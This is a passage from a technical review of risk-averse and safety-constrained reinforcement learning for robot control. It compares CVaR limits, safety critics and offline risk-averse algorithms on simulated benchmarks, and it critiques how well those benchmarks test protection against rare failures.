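Keswani and colleagues compare limits on average cost with limits on CVaR, using ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five training runs each. The four baselines that limit average cost exceeded the limit of 25 in 14 of their 40 results. The two methods that limit CVaR, the paper's own and the earlier WCSAC (worst-case soft actor-critic), exceeded it in one of 20. The paper's method had the lowest cost in seven tasks, including a tie. In one of the other three, where a simple robot has to circle, a baseline that limits average cost earned 70 points at a cost of 4, while the paper's method earned 47 at a cost of 19.

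Their method differs from the baselines in other ways, including several reward critics trained with added noise, so an experiment that varies only $\alpha$ is more informative. With $\alpha = 1$, which limits the average cost, the cost often stayed near the limit or exceeded it. Smaller values lowered the cost, and returns stayed competitive.

But limiting the average cost of the worst fifth of runs to 25 is stricter than limiting the average cost of all runs to 25. The natural control would be a lower limit on the overall average, such as 10, but the comparison doesn't include one. The reported costs are also averages, so they do not show how bad the worst runs were. In a driving simulator with random traffic, the limit was 0.1 collisions or road departures per episode. Every method settled above that limit, although the two CVaR methods came closest.

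*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares both kinds of limit on a simulated wheeled robot. Its method, VIA, adds a CVaR limit to TD3. Each step has a cost of 1 if the robot is too close to an obstacle.

| Method | What training limits | Runs with a collision | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
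| TD3 | nothing | 15.0% | not reported |
| SAC-Lagrangian | average cost | 36.0% | 3.52 |
| RCPO | average cost | 4.0% | 1.17 |
| WCSAC | CVaR of cost | 12.0% | 1.79 |
| CVaR-CPO | CVaR of cost | 24.0% | 3.22 |
| VIA | CVaR of cost | 1.7% | 1.52 |

The kind of limit explains little of these results, since both groups include a method that collided more often than TD3 did without any limit. VIA did best, but its margin over RCPO is smaller than the spread of 4.9 percentage points reported for each method.

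RCPO also had a lower average cost than VIA but more collisions. One likely reason is that a collision ends the run and stops cost from accumulating, so a quick crash can add up to less cost than a long drive beside a wall. A limit on cost only prevents failures if the cost accurately reflects them.

He and colleagues also ran a formal check on each trained network. For a given state, the check bounds the actions the policy could choose if its sensor readings were slightly wrong, and tests whether all of them keep a safe margin. VIA passed in 99.1% of the states tested. Unconstrained TD3 had the second-highest pass rate, 98.4%, despite its collisions, so a high pass rate is not good evidence that a policy avoids crashes.

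### Rejecting dangerous actions

A safety critic predicts the probability that an action will lead to failure, so that the agent can reject the action before taking it. In *Learning to be Safe* (2020), Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues train one with a Bellman equation. If $I(s)$ is 1 in a failure state and 0 elsewhere, then

$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) = I(s) + \big(1 - I(s)\big)\,\gamma_{\text{safe}}\;\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{safe}}(s',a')\big].$$

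The agent samples several actions from its policy and discards those whose predicted probability of failure is above a threshold. If none remain, it takes the action with the lowest predicted probability. The critic first trains in a setting where failures are tolerable, for example in simulation or at low speed, and then restricts the agent while it learns a harder task. The critic's training data comes from runs in which the agent already follows these restrictions. Otherwise the critic would overestimate the risk of a harmless action merely because an untrained policy did something reckless afterward.

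The discount factor makes distant failures look less likely than they are. With $\gamma_{\text{safe}} = 0.95$, a fall that is certain to happen in 50 steps is counted as having a probability of about 0.08, which is low enough to meet a limit of 0.1.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested the method in simulation. In a task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the agent fell in about 1% of episodes while learning. A four-legged robot learning to run faster fell about 5% of the time, and an agent without the safety critic fell about three times as often. The safety critic also led to fewer failures than a risk-averse baseline, but that baseline was the Gaussian-critic algorithm that chose full throttle in the car task, not one of the best risk-averse methods. In a third task, a robot hand dropped a cube less often but also turned it less well. The threshold directly controlled how cautious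 the agent was. It walked around the lava pits at 0.05 and crossed between them at 0.2.

They also prove that the policy stays within the threshold throughout training, but only under strong assumptions. The critic has to be exact, its training data has to cover everything the agent later encounters, and a safe action must always exist. The proof also assumes that any action that can lead directly to failure does so with a probability above the threshold, which excludes the rare failures that matter most in deployment.

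*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) trains its critic to overestimate the probability of failure because the critic's estimates are inexact. This is a sensible response to epistemic uncertainty, but the paper notes that without assumptions about the environment, it can only make failure less likely. A designer can also add a safety filter to a policy after training. In *DiffCVaR*'s (2026) tests of robot navigation among 20 moving obstacles, such a filter raised the success rate of learned policies, but building the safety layer into training worked better.

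### When conditions change

A policy that stays within its limit in training may exceed it on a robot with more friction or a heavier load. *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Queeney and Benosman, 2023) addresses this by applying a risk measure to uncertainty about the environment instead of to randomness within it. For each recorded step, the algorithm generates five alternative outcomes by stretching or shrinking the observed change in state by up to 20%. It sorts them from worst to best and gives the worst about 46% of the weight, compared with 20% in a plain average. It does this for both reward and cost.

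The policies were trained on five simulated tasks and tested under altered physical conditions. The table gives the share of cases in which a policy still met its limit on average cost.

| Training method | Limit met |
|---|---|
| Standard constrained training | 51% |
| Invented outcomes, plain average | 74% |
| Invented outcomes, risk-averse weights | 80% |
| Randomised simulator, varying the property changed in the test | 76% |
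| Randomised simulator, varying a different property | 55% |
| Adversary that sometimes takes over the controls | 82% |

The risk-averse version also earned 8% more reward than standard constrained training and had about half the cost. But 23 of the 29 percentage points it gained came from training on varied outcomes, and only six came from weighting the bad outcomes more heavily. Randomising the simulator did almost as well when the designers varied the right property, but hardly helped otherwise.

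## Simulated tasks with a region of noisy reward

Researchers often test risk-averse training on simulated robots by adding random noise with a mean of zero to the reward in one region of the track. Time spent there makes the robot's return more variable but leaves the mean unchanged. A method succeeds if its policy spends few time steps in the region and still earns a good mean return.

Luo and colleagues built a version of these tasks in 2023 to compare Gini deviation with variance. They defined the noisy region by the robot's position, following earlier research on inferring constraints. Several later papers have adapted this version.

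### How the tasks are built

The inverted pendulum task is a version of the pole-balancing task CartPole with continuous actions. The cart earns 1 point per step for up to 500 steps, and the episode ends early if the pole tilts by more than 0.2 radians. Whenever the cart's position is above 0.01, the simulator adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 10 to the reward. Balancing the pole in this region for a whole episode gives a mean return of 500 with a standard deviation of $10\sqrt{500} \approx 224$, while balancing it just to the left of the region gives a return of 500 every time.

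The half-cheetah and the swimmer (a chain of three segments) normally earn reward only for speed to the right. Luo and colleagues rewarded speed in both directions, so the robot can move away from the noisy region without losing reward, and added the robot's position to its observation. Granados and Pacheco kept both changes and added the ant, a four-legged robot.

In the lunar lander task, a craft earns 100 points for coming to rest on the ground. Luo and colleagues added one large random reward for landing to the right of the middle of the landing pad.

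The table gives each noisy region and the standard deviation of its noise.

| Task | Luo and colleagues, 2023 | Luo and colleagues, 2025 | Granados and Pacheco, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | position above 0.01; 10 | position above 0.01; 10 | position above 0.01; 1 |
| Half-cheetah | position below −3; 10 | position below −0.5; 50 | position below −3; 10 |
| Swimmer | position above 0.5; 10 | – | position above 0.5; 10 |
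| Ant | – | – | position above 0.5; 7 |
| Lunar lander | right half; 90 | right half; 100 | – |

The designers wanted tasks in which anyone can recognise a risk-averse policy. When Zhang and colleagues first benchmarked mean-variance methods in MuJoCo, they compared scores on a risk-aware performance metric, but nobody can tell by watching an ordinary gait whether it is cautious. With a noisy region, one can count the steps spent inside. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* notes that a risk-neutral agent has no incentive to avoid such a region, so consistent avoidance is good evidence that the risk term is doing something. (That paper uses a grid world instead of MuJoCo, on the grounds that MuJoCo tasks mix different kinds of uncertainty and obscure any reduction in variance.)

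Evaluating a policy requires both the share of steps it spends in the noisy region and its mean return. A cart that drops its pole immediately, outside the region, avoids the region completely but fails the task. In Luo and colleagues' 2024 experiments, the plain CVaR gradient kept the half-cheetah and the ant out of the noisy region, but only because both stayed close to where they started. In Luo and Delage's pendulum experiment, return capping earned high returns but did not consistently avoid the region.

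Luo and colleagues used only MuJoCo tasks where risk-neutral learning still worked after they added noise to the reward. In other tasks, it failed under similar noise, so they could not have told why a risk-averse method failed. This choice is sensible, but it limits the results to tasks where a risk-neutral learner can cope with the noise.

### Gini deviation against variance

In 2023, Luo and colleagues trained each method ten times, using a different random seed each time. They tested each policy at regular intervals, for 20 episodes in the MuJoCo tasks and 10 in the lunar lander. On the pendulum, half-cheetah and swimmer, the Gini deviation method earned higher returns and visited the noisy region less than the methods that penalise the variance of the return.

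Mean-variance policy iteration also learned to avoid the region in all three tasks. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that it has an advantage here, because the tasks add noise at each step and the method penalises variance from step to step.

They therefore designed two more tasks, in which the noise starts just to the right of the starting line and fades as the robot moves forward. Its standard deviation is $10(1 - x/20)$ at position $x$, and only forward speed pays. Gini deviation was the only method that clearly learned to move forward. This is a useful check on learning, but less useful as a test of caution, because running forward also maximises the mean return. A risk-neutral agent should do the same. (Read literally, the formula also makes the noise grow again after 20 units.)

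In the lunar lander task, none of the variance-based methods learned a reasonable policy. The policy trained with Gini deviation earned about as much reward as the risk-neutral baseline and landed more often on the side without noisy reward.

### Nine measures compared

In 2025, Luo and colleagues extended the comparison to nine measures of variability, again with ten seeds. Besides the measures already described, they tested mean deviation (the average distance from the mean), mean-median deviation (the average distance from the median) and the inter-quantile range, which they set as the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles of return.

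Variance and semi-variance were unstable throughout. In the lunar lander, agents trained with CVaR deviation, Gini deviation, mean deviation or semi-deviation landed on the quiet side in more than 80% of runs, compared with less than 60% for standard deviation and mean-median deviation. On the half-cheetah, agents trained with any measure except variance and semi-variance spent less time in the noisy region and earned higher returns than risk-neutral PPO. Luo and colleagues conclude that CVaR deviation and Gini deviation are the most reliable across all the tasks.

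The higher returns on the half-cheetah are surprising, since caution normally lowers mean return. One likely reason is that noise with a standard deviation of 50 per step hides the reward for running well, so a robot that leaves the region learns from cleaner data. That benefit would be much smaller if the hazard were a rare accident, because most of the training data would be clean anyway.

The pendulum results are especially informative because each penalty's strength is easy to calculate. Episodes in this version last 300 steps. If a cart balances in the noise throughout, its return is a sum of normal draws, so it is normally distributed with a standard deviation of about $10\sqrt{300} \approx 173$. For such returns, each of the nine measures is a fixed multiple of the standard deviation or the variance. The table uses the $\lambda$ that Luo and colleagues chose for each measure and ignores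 their slight discounting.

| Measure | λ | Points subtracted for a full episode in the noise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.2 | 6,000 | no reasonable policy |
| Semi-variance | 0.4 | 6,000 | no reasonable policy |
| Standard deviation | 0.6 | 104 | unsteady avoidance |
| Semi-deviation | 0.8 | 98 | avoided the noise |
| CVaR deviation, α = 0.2 | 0.4 | 97 | avoided the noise |
| Inter-quantile range | 0.2 | 89 | avoided the noise, but learned slowly |
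| Mean deviation | 0.6 | 83 | avoided the noise |
| Mean-median deviation | 0.6 | 83 | high return, no clear avoidance |
| Gini deviation | 0.6 | 59 | avoided the noise, slightly more slowly |

The penalties on variance and semi-variance were therefore at least 50 times as strong as the others. Each step in the noisy region earns 1 point but adds 100 to the variance, which subtracts 20 points from the score at $\lambda = 0.2$. While the cart spends more than a twentieth of its time there, as it may well do early in training, it can improve its score by dropping the pole sooner. To match the other penalties, $\lambda$ would have to be about 0.003, but the smallest value Luo and colleagues tried on this task was 0.2.

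The same thing happens in the lunar lander. A policy that always lands on the right has a variance of at least 10,000, which at $\lambda = 0.4$ gives a penalty of at least 4,000 points, against a reward of 100 for landing. Always landing on the left would still be best, but an agent that has learned to land and not yet which side to land on scores higher by not landing.

Luo and colleagues attribute the failure of the variance penalty to unstable gradients, and their measurements in the maze support this. The penalty was also too large, which was probably a second cause. The comparison shows that a variance penalty is hard to tune, which matters to engineers, but it is weaker evidence that a well-tuned one would fail.

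Mean deviation and mean-median deviation are equal for normal returns, so they subtract the same amount here, yet only mean deviation produced clear avoidance. The difference must come largely from how well the algorithm can estimate and follow each gradient. The comparison therefore mostly ranks the measures by how easy they are to train on, and provides little evidence about which would best protect a machine from a rare disaster.

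### The entropic measure on the same tracks

Granados and Pacheco first checked rsEAC, their actor-critic for the entropic risk measure, on the pendulum with five seeds. The agent avoided the noisy region at $\beta = -1$ and preferred it at $\beta = 1$, earning high returns in both cases. Testing both signs of $\beta$ is more informative than testing for avoidance alone, because an agent might avoid the region for an unrelated reason.

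They also reduced the noise on this task from a standard deviation of 10 to 1. For normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the entropic measure changes the value of a step by $\beta\sigma^2/2$, ignoring discounting. With $\sigma = 1$ and $\beta = -1$, a step in the region is worth half a point instead of one, so keeping the pole up is still better than dropping it. With $\sigma = 10$, a step would be worth −49 points, and the best policy in the region would be to drop the pole immediately.

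The swimmer, half-cheetah and ant experiments used ten seeds, a million training steps per run and 20 test episodes per evaluation. rsEAC spent little time in the noisy regions. It performed about as well as mean-variance policy iteration on the swimmer and half-cheetah and better on the ant. In all three tasks, it also beat R-AC, an earlier entropic method that learns the exponentiated value directly.

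The comparison with R-AC is good evidence that the numerical remedies work on larger problems. In two of the three tasks, however, the entropic measure did no better than mean-variance policy iteration, which penalizes step-to-step variance. The tasks contain no rare losses, so they could hardly have shown an advantage in handling them.

### A hazard that does no harm

The noise changes the robot's score but does not affect its body or movements. A half-cheetah can run through the region for a whole episode and start the next one undamaged. The pendulum can fail physically when its pole falls over, but this only shortens the episode and lowers the return. In *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR* (2026), which uses the same pendulum task, the noise stays between −20 and 20, so no single step can lose more than 19 points.

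In 2023, Luo and colleagues also made the pendulum's random starting speed 20 times smaller, so that an initial push would not carry the cart into the region. Time spent there is therefore easier to interpret, because it is more likely to result from the policy. But unexpected pushes are also a common cause of failure in real robots. A cart that balances at 0.009 scores as well as one that stays far from the region, so the task does little to reward policies that prepare for a disturbance.

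The agent can also learn exactly where the hazard is, because the boundary never moves, the observation includes the robot's position, and every step inside the region gives another sample of the noise. A robot that spends only 1% of a million training steps there still gets 10,000 samples. As in the speed-limit car task, the uncertainty is almost entirely aleatoric, so avoiding the region is no evidence of how an agent would handle dangers absent from training.

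Avoiding the noisy region also reduces the mean return very little. On the pendulum, the mean return is the same on both sides of the boundary, so even a tiny $\lambda$ makes the less noisy side optimal. The task therefore cannot test whether a method would give up the right amount of speed for a real reduction in danger. On the half-cheetah and swimmer, the main decision is which way to run, and this is usually fixed once during training, so ten seeds are closer to ten independent binary outcomes than to 200 independent test episodes.

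### Good luck and bad luck

Half the draws in a noisy region increase the reward. An agent that avoids the region avoids those gains as well as the losses, so the test doesn't show whether it would avoid losses alone. We can see how much this matters by changing the shape of the noise while keeping its mean at zero and its standard deviation at 10. In one version, each step has a one-in-10,000 chance of losing 1,000 points and otherwise gains 0.1. In another, each step has the same chance of gaining 1,000 points and otherwise loses 0.1. The table shows the results for a pendulum that spends 300 steps in each kind of noise, compared with a return of exactly 300 outside the region.

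| Noise | Mean return | Variance | Gini deviation | Mean of worst fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, as in the tests | 300 | 30,000 | 98 | 58 |
| Rare loss of 1,000 | 300 | 30,000 | 29 | 180 |
| Rare gain of 1,000 | 300 | 30,000 | 29 | 270 |

Variance and Gini deviation are again the same for the rare disaster and the rare windfall. CVaR differs between the two, but at this risk level it is worse for normal noise than for the rare disaster. With normal noise, all three measures lead to the same policy, so the standard test doesn't show the differences that matter most for safety.

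The inter-quantile range ignores the worst tenth of runs, so a policy that wrecked the robot in one run out of twenty could receive no penalty. Yet on the half-cheetah, policies trained with this measure avoided the noisy region better than those trained with any of the other eight, which suggests that the task is not a good test of protection against rare failures.

Luo and colleagues tried skewed noise in 2025, in one of four versions of their maze. The risky cell in that version never gives more than 9 points but has a long tail of losses, and about one visit in 270 loses more than 100. Agents trained with CVaR deviation, Gini deviation, mean deviation and semi-deviation all learned the longer, safer route, while those trained with standard deviation did worse than they had with normal noise. This is better evidence than the noisy tracks provide, because here the large surprises are all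 bad. But about one visit in seven loses more than 10 points, so the agent gets plenty of warning before a large loss.

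## Simulated tasks with rare damage penalties

Unlike zero-mean noise, a damage penalty lowers the average reward, and the robot brings the risk on itself by running too fast, leaning too far or entering a dangerous area. Armengol Urpí and colleagues built tasks of this kind for the half-cheetah, the walker and the hopper. The walker and the hopper fall if they lean to twice the angle at which penalties begin, and a fall ends the episode. *Conservative Offline Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Jayaraman and Bastani, 2021) added two navigation tasks, in which a point mass or the ant must reach a goal and can shorten the trip by crossing a circular danger zone.

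| Task | Risky when | Points lost | Chance per risky step | Average loss per risky step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | speed above 4 (medium data) or 10 (expert data) | 70 | 0.1 | 7 |
| Walker | leaning more than 0.5 radians | 30 | 0.1 | 3 |
| Hopper | leaning more than 0.1 radians | 50 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Risky PointMass | inside the zone | 50 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Risky Ant | inside the zone | 50 or 90 | 0.1 or 0.05 | 5 or 4.5 |

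(The paper's description of the ant task contains both versions of the penalty.)

The average losses in the last column also lower a risk-neutral agent's score, and in most of these tasks they seem large enough to make caution the best policy on average. The half-cheetah earns roughly one point per step for each unit of forward speed. With the threshold at 4, it would have to run at about 11 to earn as much on average as it does just below the threshold. In the point-mass task, an extra step outside the zone lowers the score by at most 1.4 points, while each step inside adds an average loss of 5.

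The ant task is an exception because a detour can lose more points than it saves in penalties. The ant loses one point per step for each unit of distance from the goal, or about 7 points per step at the centre of the zone. In the other tasks, a risk-neutral method that keeps incurring penalties has probably failed to maximise its own objective.

### Learning caution from recordings

Both groups train offline, so the algorithm learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour and never acts in the environment. This is attractive for physical machines because trial and error can break them. But the critic then has to estimate the value of actions that are not in the recordings. If it overestimates one, no new experience corrects the error, and the Bellman update spreads it to earlier states. The actor compounds the problem by choosing the actions whose values are most overestimated.

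Armengol Urpí and colleagues' algorithm, O-RAAC (offline risk-averse actor-critic), deals with this by imitation. One network learns to produce actions like the recorded ones, and another adds a correction:

$$\pi(s) = b + \lambda\,\xi(s,b).$$

Here $b$ is an imitated action, $\xi$ is the correction, and $\lambda$ now limits the size of the correction. The algorithm trains $\xi$ to raise the worst tenth of the returns that the distributional critic predicts. The best limit depends on the task. With a very small $\lambda$, the policy takes as much risk as the recorded behavior, while a large one allows actions that the critic cannot evaluate. On the half-cheetah, imitation alone had a mean return of 354 but only 10 in the worst tenth of runs. The risk-averse actor without imitation scored about −50 on both measures.

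Ma and colleagues' algorithm, CODAC (conservative offline distributional actor-critic), lets the policy choose any action but makes the critic pessimistic about those missing from the data. It adds a penalty to the critic's usual quantile-regression loss:

$$c\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sum_a e^{Z(s,a;\tau)} - Z(s,a_{\text{rec}};\tau)\Big],$$

where $a_{\text{rec}}$ is the recorded action and $c$ sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm is close to the highest prediction for any action in that state. Reducing the penalty therefore lowers the prediction for whichever action looks best and raises the one for the recorded action. CODAC applies this at every quantile level $\tau$, so it also lowers the critic's estimate of the worst returns after an unfamiliar action.

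The two approaches can produce critics that differ greatly in accuracy. Ma and colleagues compared the critics' predictions with simulated returns on the ordinary walker task, using data from a controller that was still learning. O-RAAC's critic predicted a return of about 770,000 points, but the simulated return averaged 118. CODAC's critic predicted 98, and the simulated return was 127.

They also prove that, in a task with finitely many states and actions, a strong enough penalty keeps every predicted quantile below the true one with high probability. But they assume that the density of returns never falls below some positive number $\zeta$. A rare disaster spreads a tiny probability over a wide range of returns, which makes $\zeta$ tiny. In the version with squared distances, the required penalty grows as $1/\zeta$, so the guarantee is hardest to obtain for rare disasters.

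### Tests of O-RAAC

The recordings come from D4RL, a public collection of offline training data. Its medium data come from a half-trained controller, and its expert data from a fully trained one. Armengol Urpí and colleagues compared O-RAAC with BEAR, a risk-neutral method, and with O-D4PG, a risk-neutral version of O-RAAC that keeps the imitation and the distributional critic but maximises the mean. Each cell gives the mean of the worst tenth of runs, followed by the overall mean.

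| Task and data | O-RAAC | O-D4PG | BEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium | 214 / 331 | 66 / 341 | 15 / 312 |
| Half-cheetah, expert | 595 / 1,180 | 556 / 1,010 | 44 / 557 |
| Walker, medium | 751 / 1,282 | 31 / 308 | 517 / 1,318 |
| Walker, expert | 1,172 / 2,006 | 773 / 1,870 | 1,017 / 1,783 |
| Hopper, medium | 1,416 / 1,482 | 1,008 / 1,098 | 1,252 / 1,575 |
| Hopper, expert | 980 / 1,385 | 606 / 783 | 852 / 1,180 |

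O-RAAC had the highest return in the worst tenth of runs in all six rows. The half-cheetah with medium data is the clearest case, because O-RAAC and its counterpart earned almost the same mean return and differed mainly in their bad runs. On the walker with medium data, the counterpart earned less than a quarter of O-RAAC's mean, so it had not learned to walk well, and its bad runs are weak evidence of recklessness.

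The scores also don't show an important failure, which is that the walker with the best worst-tenth return fell sooner than the others. With medium data, that walker, trained with O-RAAC, lasted 397 of the possible 500 steps on average, and BEAR's lasted 468. A version of O-RAAC that targeted the worst quarter of returns lasted 479 steps, but its worst-tenth mean was only 497. A walker that falls loses only the points it would have earned afterwards, so an owner who has to repair a fallen robot could easily rank the walkers the other way round.

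Targeting the worst quarter also gave better results for the worst tenth of half-cheetah runs than targeting the worst tenth itself, 252 against 214 with medium data and 695 against 595 with expert data. One likely reason is that the actor's estimate of the worst tenth is noisy, because it uses only eight random quantile levels and few recorded steps carry information about the lowest ones.

Armengol Urpí and colleagues also used the simulator to choose their policies. They tested each policy for 20 episodes at regular points during training and kept the version that did best in its worst two episodes, or worst tenth. They then measured that version on 100 new episodes. Ma and colleagues likewise chose CODAC's settings by running policies in the simulator, and they list this as a limitation. On a real robot, either procedure would mean trying out many untested policies, which offline training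 is supposed to avoid.

### Crossing the danger zone

For their navigation tasks, Ma and colleagues recorded everything a risk-neutral agent did while it learned online, over 100 episodes with the point mass and 5,000 with the ant, so the recordings include clumsy early attempts and many trips through the danger zone. The table gives averages over five training runs, with steps in the zone totaled over 100 test episodes. CQL (conservative Q-learning) is a risk-neutral method that applies a penalty to the estimated mean return of unrecorded actions. CODAC extends that penalty to every quantile of the return.

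| Method | PointMass: mean | PointMass: worst tenth | PointMass: steps in zone | Ant: mean | Ant: worst tenth | Ant: steps in zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODAC, trained for CVaR | −6.1 | −14.7 | 0 | −456 | −687 | 348 |
| CODAC, trained for the mean | −8.6 | −52.0 | 108 | −433 | −847 | 936 |
| O-RAAC | −10.7 | −64.1 | 139 | −788 | −1,247 | 1,196 |
| CQL | −7.5 | −43.4 | 93 | −968 | −1,887 | 1,854 |

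The two versions of CODAC differ only in their objective, so comparing them shows the objective's effect. Training for CVaR kept the point mass out of the zone completely and cut the ant's time there by almost two thirds.

On the point mass, though, the cautious policy also had the better mean. The mean-trained policy spent 108 steps in the zone in total and, at 5 points per step, lost an average of 5.4 points per episode. Without those penalties, its mean would have been about −3.2, so the shortcut saved roughly 2.9 points of travel but lost nearly twice as much in penalties. Maximising the mean accurately would have kept this agent out of the zone too. It may have failed to do so because, as Ma and colleagues suggest when discussing CQL, the mean is sensitive to outliers that the training data may lack.

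The ant task is a better test of whether CVaR training trades average return for safety. The CVaR-trained policy had a slightly lower mean return and much better returns in its worst tenth of episodes, although both differences are small compared with the variation between training runs. It still spent about 3.5 steps per episode in the zone, which amounts to 17 to 35 penalties per 100 episodes, depending on which version of the penalty applies.

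O-RAAC did badly on both tasks despite training for CVaR. On the point mass, it had the worst tail and spent the most time in the zone of any method. Ma and colleagues blame imitation, since the recorded agent was risk-neutral and, early on, barely competent. This is a serious weakness for physical deployment, where recordings may well come from controllers not trained to be cautious. However, O-RAAC ran with default settings from the damage-penalty tasks, so tuning might have narrowed the gap.

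### When training for the mean worked better

Ma and colleagues also ran the damage-penalty tasks, where the case for risk-averse training looks much weaker. The table gives the mean of the worst tenth. Mixed data contain everything the medium controller did while it was learning.

| Task and data | CQL | O-RAAC | CODAC, for the mean | CODAC, for CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium | −15 | 91 | −42 | −28 |
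| Half-cheetah, mixed | 12 | 119 | 149 | 239 |
| Half-cheetah, expert | −207 | 100 | 123 | 151 |
| Hopper, medium | 693 | 768 | 953 | 976 |
| Hopper, mixed | −21 | 525 | 1,458 | 1,450 |
| Hopper, expert | 886 | 767 | 1,024 | 986 |
| Walker, medium | 1,344 | 663 | 1,159 | 902 |
| Walker, mixed | −64 | −70 | 106 | 261 |
| Walker, expert | 1,868 | 109 | 2,035 | 1,889 |

A method trained for the mean scored highest in the worst tenth of episodes on four of the nine datasets. On the walker with medium data, CQL scored 1,344 on this measure, while CODAC trained for CVaR scored 902. The five training runs varied widely, with standard deviations of 248 for CQL and 492 for CODAC, so chance may explain part of the gap. Ma and colleagues suspect that training on CVaR is unstable because its estimates have a higher variance.

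Switching CODAC's objective from the mean to CVaR improved results in the worst tenth of episodes on five datasets and worsened them on four. Ma and colleagues think that mean results and results in the worst tenth are highly correlated in these data. That fits the arithmetic above, where the penalties already lower the average return of reckless behavior.

O-RAAC also scored lower in Ma and colleagues' tests than in its original paper on all six datasets that the two papers share. The largest drop was on the walker with expert data, from 1,172 to 109. Ma and colleagues ran ten test episodes per policy, so the score for the worst tenth comes from a single episode, and Armengol Urpí and colleagues had picked the best version of each policy. Neither difference seems large enough to explain a tenfold drop.

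An independent comparison, *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025), is even less favourable to the original algorithms, O-RAAC and CODAC. Moghimi and Ku reran both on the medium data, with 80% of the weight on the worst fifth of returns and 20% on the mean. They also tested TD3BC, a risk-neutral method that adds imitation to TD3, and their own risk-averse version of it (last column), which tracks the running total and targets the return of the whole episode. The table below gives the scores for the worst fifth of runs, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert one.

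| Task | O-RAAC | CODAC | CQL | TD3BC | Risk-averse TD3BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 19 | 14 | 22 | 43 | 39 |
| Hopper | 27 | 26 | 29 | 57 | 43 |
| Walker | 6 | 3 | 52 | 70 | 82 |

CQL beat both older risk-averse algorithms on every task, though only narrowly on the first two. The last two columns are a fairer test of the objective because the methods they compare build on the same base. Risk aversion helped the walker, hurt the hopper, and made little difference on the half-cheetah.

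When Moghimi and Ku trained the agents in the simulator instead, risk-averse TD3 beat ordinary TD3 on the worst fifth in all three tasks, by 93 to 76 on the half-cheetah, 99 to 95 on the hopper and 94 to 67 on the walker. They attribute the weaker offline results to noisy estimates of the lowest quantiles, which rest on fewer samples. This is good evidence that the objective can help when data are plentiful, and that a fixed recording may not contain enough bad outcomes to train on.

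Fukazawa, Mundada and Soltani (2025) explain O-RAAC's troubles differently in *RAMAC*. They point out that a bounded correction can still push an imitated action out of the region the recordings cover, especially when that region is thin or has gaps. They measured how often a policy's action was unusually far from the nearest recorded action in a similar state. For O-RAAC, this happened in 29% of half-cheetah steps, 12% of hopper steps and 6% of walker steps.

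Their own method, RADAC, had rates of about 1%. It uses a diffusion model, which produces an action by gradually removing noise from a random sample. RADAC trains this model on both an imitation loss and a CVaR loss, so the imitation loss applies to the final action and not to an initial action that is corrected later.

RADAC had the highest worst-tenth returns on all six datasets in the main comparison. But FQL, a risk-neutral method that also uses a flexible model of the recorded actions, beat O-RAAC on five of the six. CODAC hardly learned, with mean returns between −48 and 34, whereas Ma and colleagues had reported 1,551 on the same kind of hopper data. They had tuned CODAC separately for each dataset, so its poor results here are probably due more to its settings or the implementation than to the idea behind it.

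Fukazawa and colleagues also report a second evaluation with longer episodes, in which they fixed the stopping point of training in advance. RADAC still led clearly on the half-cheetah with a mixture of medium and expert data. On the walker with the same kind of mixture, FQL did better in the worst tenth, 448 against 323, although RADAC's standard error was 757. The ranking of methods therefore depends partly on how the version of each policy to be evaluated is chosen.

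### Penalties as a stand-in for catastrophe

Each risky step has only a 0.1 probability of a penalty, but after seven such steps a penalty is more likely than not. On the half-cheetah with mixed data, CODAC trained for CVaR exceeded the speed threshold in 11% of steps, the lowest share of the four methods that Ma and colleagues measured. That is about 22 steps in an episode of 200, so if a penalty meant a broken robot, even the most cautious of the four policies would have a 90% chance of breaking it in each episode.

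As in the speed-limit car task, the penalties involve no physical damage. The researchers made the training data by taking recordings of undamaged robots and subtracting points from some of the rewards, so a policy cannot learn what damage looks like or how to behave once something has started to go wrong. The falls are more realistic because they end the episode, but they carry no penalty of their own.

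Finally, the hazard is as frequent in the recordings as in the tests. If half the steps in a million-step recording exceed the threshold, the data contain about 50,000 penalties. If each risky step instead had a one-in-a-million chance of wrecking the robot, the same recording would have a 61% chance of containing no wrecks. In that case, O-RAAC would imitate the risky steps, and nothing would lead CODAC to lower their value, because its pessimism applies to actions missing from the data, not to unrecorded outcomes of familiar actions.

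Better tasks are hard to design. Luo and Delage left the ant and half-cheetah tasks out of their 2026 experiments because a policy could earn high returns while wandering near its starting point, which made it unclear what counted as cautious. They describe designing environments with well-defined and practically relevant risk-averse objectives as a separate research problem.

One method does try to account for missing data and chance together. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *One Risk to Rule Them All*, note that O-RAAC and CODAC use one technique for unfamiliar actions and another for random losses. Their algorithm, 1R2R, trains several models of the environment on the same recordings, generates simulated experience from them, and makes the worse outcomes more likely. Suppose each model predicts a random next state with standard deviation $\sigma_A$, and the models' average predictions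 differ from one another with standard deviation $\sigma_E$. If the value of the next state changes linearly with slope $K$, then its variance is

$$K^2\big(\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_E^2\big).$$

The first term measures aleatoric uncertainty and the second epistemic uncertainty, so a risk-averse policy avoids both. In a one-step example, maximising the mean selected an action outside the recorded range, where the models' predictions were mostly extrapolation, whereas maximising CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ selected a recorded action with consistent results.

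This is a real improvement when a robot enters unfamiliar situations, because the models' predictions tend to differ there. It would help much less with an extremely rare wreck, because the models all learn from the same data, which contains no such wrecks, and will probably all predict that running fast is safe.

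## Risk-averse policies on physical robots

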